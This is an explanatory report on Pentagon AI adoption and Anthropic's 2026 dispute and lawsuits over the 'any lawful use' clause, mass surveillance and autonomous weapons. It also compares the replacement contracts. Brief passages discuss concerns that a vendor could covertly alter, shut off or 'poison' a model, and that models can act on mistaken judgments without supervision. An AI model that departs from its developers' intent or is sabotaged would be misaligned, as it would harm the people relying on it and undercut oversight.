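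The agreements also give the companies a formal way to influence policy. The companies promise to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI and to comment on its plans for adopting it. The Pentagon therefore gets advice on the pace of adoption from companies that will sell more if it moves faster. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have stressed dangers that it benefits the labs to stress, including "a purported AI arms race."

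It is sensible for the Pentagon to want these forecasts, because the labs know more than anyone else about their unreleased models and officials hope to "avoid strategic surprise." But officials could ask independent testers to check the forecasts, and Khlaaf is right that a company shouldn't be the main judge of its own product's dangers. The documents show that the companies had regular access to the people who make military AI policy, but not that any official changed a decision after hearing from them.

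### Nearly free models for civilian agencies

The developers cared even less about immediate revenue when they sold to the civilian government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT's business version for $1 each. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. All four offers came through the General Services Administration's OneGov program.

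Suppose a business license normally costs $30 a month. An agency with 10,000 users would get a year of software worth $3.6 million for $1. If it then renewed at half price, it would pay $1.8 million a year. By then its staff would have built the product into their routines, and changing suppliers would mean retraining them and rebuilding whatever they had automated. A start-up without billions from investors would find it hard to compete with a year of nearly free service.

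Agencies still got a good deal in the short term. Several companies made similar offers, so agencies could compare products before spending much money. Trying ChatGPT, for example, cost an agency one dollar. The risk of dependence is greatest for agencies that tried only one supplier. The government can reduce that risk by making sure that staff can move their files and automated tasks between products.

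Amodei linked Anthropic's offer to American leadership in AI, and the General Services Administration linked the program to the AI Action Plan. The price makes sense without either explanation, because software companies have long given products away to win customers who will pay later.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's own portal, GenAI.mil, has given far more people access to the models than the July agreements did by themselves. It went live in December 2025 with a version of Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The portal appeared so suddenly that some staff wondered whether it was genuine. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Hegseth reassured them, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. Hegseth called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption."

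Officials have published usage figures every few months. The early figures come from the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* and from DefenseScoop (2026), which quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported newer figures from Michael's deputy, James Mazol. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure.

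| Date | People using it | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | About 80,000 | Staff using any generative AI |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users in the first two months |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Users, according to Michael |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who has used it, out of 3 million |
| September 2026 | About 500,000 | People who seem to use it almost every day |
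| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in a single week |

The last figure conflicts with the 1.7 million, because a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. The lower number may have been out of date. The Pentagon had published it on August 31, when it added ChatGPT and Grok, and the new models could have attracted several hundred thousand more users in the following weeks. The two officials may also have counted differently.

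The most informative figure is 500,000, which means about one in six people in the workforce uses generative AI almost daily, a large change in less than a year. By April, staff had also created about 100,000 "agents," programs that carry out tasks for them. None of these numbers measures whether the work got better or faster, and some people presumably logged in because Hegseth had told everyone to.

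An unnamed Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was moving "at wartime speed" to deploy AI faster than its adversaries could adapt. Most of the known uses are more ordinary. ChatGPT's military version supports planning, policy, logistics and administration on unclassified networks. An organization with 3 million people would want administrative help even if it had no rivals. Mazol has said the Pentagon will also bring frontier models to secret and top secret networks, where the argument about adversaries is more relevant.

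Google gained the most from the launch. The Pentagon had said in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would join the portal. But ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until the end of August, and the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. Gemini was the only frontier model on the portal for almost nine months, although the portal's stated aim was to avoid dependence on one supplier.

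The growth in AI use has also left the Pentagon without enough compute for everyone to use the largest model for every task, and more suppliers won't solve that. Cameron Stanley, who now runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a conference in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wants staff to use models of the right size for the job, which would often be smaller and cheaper than the frontier developers' best.

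### Whether the Pentagon tested the models first

Critics of the July agreements objected most to how little the Pentagon would say about testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published a few weeks after the awards, reports that the AI office would not disclose whether it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" and use "risk management practices" throughout the prototype work.

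Khlaaf argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and that the companies' published results suggested their models wouldn't meet the usual standard for critical military systems. She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She thought the Grok episode showed that a company, or an adversary who got inside it, could change a model's behavior by editing its instructions. Reason's libertarian *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* called the awards corporate welfare and objected to ideological bias in the models, particularly Anthropic's and xAI's.

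Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's earlier AI center, was more sympathetic. He supported experimenting with the models but wanted evidence that they were reliable before anyone used them in operations. He thought the government needed to see the companies' test results and be able to run its own tests. He said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their model weights, the trained parameters, because the government could then do much more than it can with access alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and pointed instead to its safety testing and to public rankings on which Claude did well.

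The Pentagon's approach is reasonable for a real prototype. Officials can't learn how a model handles military work without trying it on some, and a $2 million trial is a cheap way to find out. Shanahan was sure that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial chatbots against the rules. If he was right, an approved portal that keeps their data on secure servers is safer than a ban they ignore.

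That defense gets weaker as the number of users grows. Khlaaf warned in 2025 that even using models for office work is risky, because they generate false information and small errors in routine documents can end up in intelligence reports or operational decisions. She was talking about four experimental contracts, but a year later half a million people were using such models almost every day, and the Pentagon was preparing to put them on its most secret networks.

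## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

In fall 2025 the Pentagon began talking to Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to first drop every restriction in its usage policy and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. By early March 2026 the Pentagon had formally declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic had sued it in two courts.

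The lawsuits have made much of the story public. The fullest account is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but her order begins with facts that neither side disputed.

### The two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 that policy let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," which roughly means letting an AI system kill without a human decision.

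The Pentagon had accepted both limits. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement.

From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept his terms.

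On January 9 Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." In the same memorandum, Hegseth judged moving too slowly a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

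The need for speed is a weak reason for the clause. Two exceptions slow a contract down only if somebody wants to do one of the two excluded things or has to stop and ask whether an exception applies. The clause would save some negotiating time, but its main effect is to settle who decides which uses are permitted.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in the press.

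### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it.

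He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense needs.

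The two threats conflict, because a supply chain risk designation treats a product as too dangerous for military systems, while the Defense Production Act treats it as essential. Hegseth could sensibly have made either threat alone, but making both in one meeting suggests that he wanted leverage over a contract term and had not concluded that Claude was unsafe. Heck said Hegseth raised no concern at the meeting about the safety or security of Anthropic's models.

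Amodei said in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump replied the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would get six months to phase it out, and he threatened criminal consequences if the company didn't help. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

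Hegseth's order went far beyond military systems. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes an earlier ruling in which Lin wrote that the order would have barred a company using Claude for its customer service chatbot from remaining a defense contractor.

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood.

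The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael's four-page risk assessment, in which he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat, is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received its notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for the Pentagon

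Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misuses the military, but not Anthropic's chief executive. A supplier that forbids lawful uses because it thinks the law is inadequate substitutes its own judgment for the legislature's. Some people who like Anthropic's two limits would dislike another company's. A developer with large investments in China, for example, might rule out using its model to defend Taiwan.

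The Pentagon also has to know that its tools will work in a war. Michael told the court that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. But a ship's crew with drones a minute away would have little time to get an exception by phone, so Michael's objection is fair even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession.

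Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working.

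This is weak evidence for such a serious suspicion. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a company creates "operational uncertainty" when it supplies critical AI and keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the second lawsuit, where every other outside brief the court listed supported Anthropic.

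Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, he said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, accepting the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and its remaining concern would be borderline cases. For example, Anthropic might classify a system that fires at incoming missiles while an officer watches a screen as autonomous when the Pentagon would not, and the Pentagon didn't want Anthropic's view to matter in such cases.

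### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic has a different reason for each limit. It told the Pentagon that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Language models sometimes act on mistaken judgments or depart from what their developers intended, which is more dangerous when nobody is supervising them. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails because it trained and tested the model. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon on January 15 that the proposed limits came from this knowledge and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

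This makes the limit look more like the maximum load in an aircraft manual than a veto. An air force doesn't usually think the manufacturer usurps its command by printing one. The comparison is imperfect, because an air force that overloads its own plane in an emergency doesn't normally break a contract. A limit based on reliability should also disappear once the models are reliable enough. Amodei allowed for that in his public statement by referring to what "today's technology" can do.

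Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that the model would work too well. Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." If he is right, "any lawful use" isn't much protection, since the law still permits practices that used to be harmless only because nobody had the staff to carry them out. His essay gives the example of recording conversations in public places. Parnell's answer that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't settle this, because the disagreement is over practices that may be legal. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

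Amodei has asked for a new law, which is the obvious remedy for an outdated one. Until Congress acts, a contract term is a poor substitute. Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce its limits on Pentagon systems or see what officials ask Claude to do there, so the limits depend almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. A reluctant officer could still cite the limits as grounds for objecting.

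Anthropic's inability to enforce the limits also gives the Pentagon less reason for its main fear. The company cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

Anthropic had its own interests in keeping the limits. Its reputation for safety helps it sell to cautious businesses, and it told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. It had already agreed to cyberattacks and intelligence work, so it wasn't refusing to help the military fight.

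Each side's best argument is good. The Pentagon shouldn't have to buy a product whose maker can restrict lawful uses of it, and Anthropic shouldn't have to sell its product for uses it thinks are dangerous. The Pentagon could have satisfied both by ending the contract and buying from another company, a switch Amodei had offered to make easier. Neither argument justifies barring a defense contractor from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

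### What the two positions mean for competition with China

Trump's and Hegseth's posts were about who commands the American military, and neither mentioned China. The Pentagon could still have made a reasonable argument based on the rivalry with China, at least about autonomous weapons. Chinese developers can hardly impose limits like Anthropic's on their own military. In a war over Taiwan, jamming might cut the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that could finish its mission alone would then be more useful, and a military whose suppliers had ruled such drones out would be at a disadvantage.

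That argument works only if the drone can tell a warship from a ferry. If Anthropic is right that its models aren't good enough yet, using them this way would not help the United States beat China. The argument also doesn't support the other disputed use, mass surveillance of Americans, which would give the Pentagon no advantage over the Chinese military. Catching Chinese spies doesn't require watching everyone.

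Excluding Claude also weakens the military, by an amount that depends on how good the replacements are. The government seemed reluctant to do without Anthropic. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, the company gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work, having first briefed senior officials on the model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, according to press reports in the court record. Amodei and White House officials also discussed working together on the model that month. A government that expects a close contest with China in computer security has good reason to work with Anthropic, but it is odd to do so while suspecting the company of sabotage.

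Anthropic's position is consistent with its version of the China argument. The surveillance limit follows from Amodei's rule against uses of AI that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. The limit on autonomous weapons is harder to reconcile with that argument. If the models become reliable and China deploys autonomous weapons in large numbers, Anthropic will have to drop the limit or explain why a democracy should fight without such weapons. Amodei's forecasts also make the Pentagon's insistence easier to understand, because a defense secretary who believed them would be very unlikely to let a supplier decide how the military uses AI.

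People can evidently want to beat China and still side with Anthropic against the Pentagon, as some who work on competition with China did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting the company from a group that included ChinaTalk and Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan.

Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic's calls for faster military adoption shaped the "any lawful use" policy, which Anthropic opposed. Perhaps no other frontier developer had made the argument about beating China to Washington at greater length, but doing so did not protect Anthropic.

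### Two laws with different definitions

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic. Challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
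| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign powers would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers through a global supply chain. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the law described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." To use the law, the secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

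### The California rulings

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

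On August 27 she made the result final, granting Anthropic summary judgment, which a judge may do without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The Northern District of California decided five main points:

- **The definition.** Section 3252 is about covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about contract terms.
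- **The procedure.** Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would do, but nothing in the record discussed any. Pentagon rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.
- **The reasons.** In March, Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.
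- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment.
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted.

On the last point, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies without following the right procedure. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less protection.

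The government admitted that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and argued that the court should assume he hadn't meant it. Lin declined to assume that about an order Hegseth had announced as final and never withdrawn.

Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, mostly because the company hadn't argued it properly. She also ruled for some agencies that had not taken part in the ban or had taken only temporary steps. She repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

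### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the second case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. The United States was fighting Iran, and Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict. The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness." The decision was only interim, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

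At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, in an opinion by Katsas.

The majority relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas assumed that the company's intentions were noble, but held that this wording requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that the test is the company's conduct, whatever its reasons.

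Anthropic said it could not shut Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a better argument than the one about shutting Claude off in battle, because a military that has to replace its models every few months depends on the developer's future choices, and testing may not catch every flaw.

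But every AI developer, including OpenAI and Google, trains each new version of its models, and any of those models might contain something that tests would miss. If training a model to behave in a certain way counts as manipulating it, and motive is irrelevant, the secretary could probably designate any AI supplier whose terms he disliked. The majority's best reply is that Anthropic had insisted on limits the Pentagon found unacceptable, which made the risk more than theoretical in its case.

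Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" in light of the words near it. The same list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she took it to mean deliberate subversion and deception. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the opposite of what she wrote and may be a slip.)

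Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Henderson. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Henderson's interpretation seems more natural. It would be odd for Congress to put a general power over contract terms in a law whose title is about supply chain security and whose list of dangers begins with sabotage. In the majority's favor, "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary," and a later Congress presumably chose those words for a reason.

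### Where the two courts conflict

The two rulings can both be right about the definitions, because Lin applied a narrower law and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under it. The courts' disagreement over free speech is harder to explain, because the same First Amendment applies in both.

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a major reason for the government's actions. Michael said in his assessment that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its views on regulating AI.

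The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin also had to judge the February 27 posts, which insulted the company over its politics, and a ban that covered agencies with no role in defense. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and on that narrower question the evidence better supports its view. In his February 24 ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign a contract term, not that it stop talking to reporters, and Michael was still trying to agree on wording a day after the designation. If Anthropic had refused quietly, the Pentagon might well have excluded it anyway, but it is much harder to believe that Trump would have ordered the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude.

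The courts also differed on whether the lack of advance notice mattered. The D.C. Circuit held that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and Hegseth had rejected the company's response on June 3. Hegseth had publicly said on February 27 that his decision was final, so an earlier hearing might have changed nothing, but that is an uncomfortable reason to excuse the government from holding one. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

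### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

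The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but judges might make an exception for a split decision on a new use of a national security law.

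For now, Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies buy Claude and defense contractors use it in non-military work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps it out of the Pentagon's systems. Appeals in both cases could take years. If Anthropic won them all, the Pentagon would have to withdraw the label, but it could still refuse to buy Claude without an "any lawful use" clause.

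## The companies that replaced Anthropic in classified work

The Pentagon began lining up other suppliers before its talks with Anthropic collapsed. On February 23, 2026, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. OpenAI reached an agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and Google followed in late April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up that had not yet released a model.

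All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use," according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, but not all of them were substitutes for Claude. Only OpenAI, Google and xAI offered leading proprietary models of their own. Microsoft and Amazon joined mainly as infrastructure companies, and Emil Michael said the group also included open-source suppliers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) couldn't establish whether all eight yet had clearance to run on classified networks.

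### The terms

OpenAI has published more of its contract than the other companies have, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Information reported the wording of Google's contract, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Little is public about xAI's terms beyond the "any lawful use" clause.

| | OpenAI | Google (reported) | xAI (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
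| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | Any lawful purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them, or for selecting targets, without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
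| Safety filters | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
| The company's power to object | It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | No right to veto lawful decisions | Not public |

Google's contract looks like the weakest of those whose wording has come out. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. He also cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the ones it chose to publish (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

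A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." The qualification could mean that mass surveillance is acceptable if a person oversees it, and neither the statement nor the reported contract specifies how much oversight is appropriate. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that one advocacy group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to consider an AI weapon's decision. Under a looser standard, an officer given two seconds would still count as a human in the loop.

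### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI announced its agreement on Saturday, February 28, and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI was already adding to the text of the agreement by Monday.

The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information." Critics saw a loophole, because agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers, and the Pentagon could argue that information anyone can buy isn't private. Altman went back to Michael, and they agreed on wording that prohibits the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), nobody had formally signed the new language when OpenAI announced it. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence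 agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday." He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies and avoid something worse, but had ended up looking "opportunistic and sloppy." He also said that protecting Americans' civil liberties was critical and that he wanted to make the point about purchased data especially clear.

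This account is fair about the timing but generous about the text. OpenAI had written on Saturday that it was "confident" nobody could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans under the deal. The addition made a difference, so the first version had not ensured that. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the text quickly, since some customers were boycotting ChatGPT and employees were objecting.

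It is harder to explain why the Pentagon agreed to the revision. It had told Anthropic that it would accept no limits beyond the law. Three days after the deadline, it agreed with OpenAI on a limit that seems to go further than the law. A Pentagon official told Axios this proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place," and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas." Perhaps the Pentagon could accept a limit that read as its own understanding of its legal duties, but not one that a supplier appeared to be imposing. OpenAI's new clause does begin "Consistent with applicable laws," which would have let both sides claim they had not conceded.

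### One use under each contract

Applying each contract to the same request makes them easier to compare. Suppose a military analyst buys a year of location records for a million American phones and asks a model to find the people whose movements resemble those of a suspected Chinese spy. The purpose is legitimate, but the model has to examine the movements of a million people.

The legal experts in Nolan's article say the government can lawfully buy such data and feed it to AI, even though the result may amount to mass surveillance. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Toh and Mullins say Palantir's Maven software already holds data from brokers, but they don't say the data includes Americans' location records.

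**Anthropic's original policy** prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and this search would probably have violated it. But Anthropic couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do on Pentagon systems, so it would have had to trust the analyst.

**OpenAI's first text** would probably have allowed the search. The Pentagon could have argued that purchased records weren't private information and that looking for a spy wasn't "unconstrained."

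**OpenAI's revised text** probably prohibits the request, because the text names purchased data. The analyst could still argue that the surveillance of Americans wasn't "deliberate," since the target was a foreign agent. OpenAI's filters might catch the request, but they might not be able to identify the phones' owners if the analyst supplied only device numbers and coordinates.

Google's reported text says the model shouldn't do this without appropriate human oversight, and the analyst reading the results might count as that oversight. On Bullock's reading, Google would have to help change the settings if Gemini refused a request for a lawful search.

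**xAI's reported terms** contain no test except legality, so the search would go ahead.

An analyst blocked by OpenAI's contract could therefore turn to another supplier. The Pentagon wants several models on its classified networks so that users can switch between them, which means a strict contract with one company does little to restrain the Pentagon as a whole. Even if OpenAI's clause is as good as Altman says, it mostly determines whether OpenAI takes part in the work it prohibits.

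### Whether the limits survived

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and that it protects them better. After the revision, that claim is reasonable for surveillance. The ban on using purchased data is specific, and if OpenAI can run its own filters and place cleared staff with the military, it can notice violations in a way that Anthropic couldn't.

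The claim is much weaker on weapons. OpenAI's public red line is no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract says only that the model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI's clause therefore prohibits only what the Pentagon already prohibits, whereas Anthropic had wanted to prohibit a use that the Pentagon might consider lawful.

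One of OpenAI's two answers is that the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its directive. But the published text attaches a date only to the directive's testing requirements, not to the clause on human control. The unpublished text may be clearer.

The other answer relies on a physical limit. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposes his company's deal agrees that today's language models are too large and slow for a drone. This makes it hard to put ChatGPT inside a weapon that has lost contact with its base, but it does much less to prevent a model in a data center from picking targets while an officer approves them in batches. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central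 Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, even though the model wasn't on board any of the missiles.

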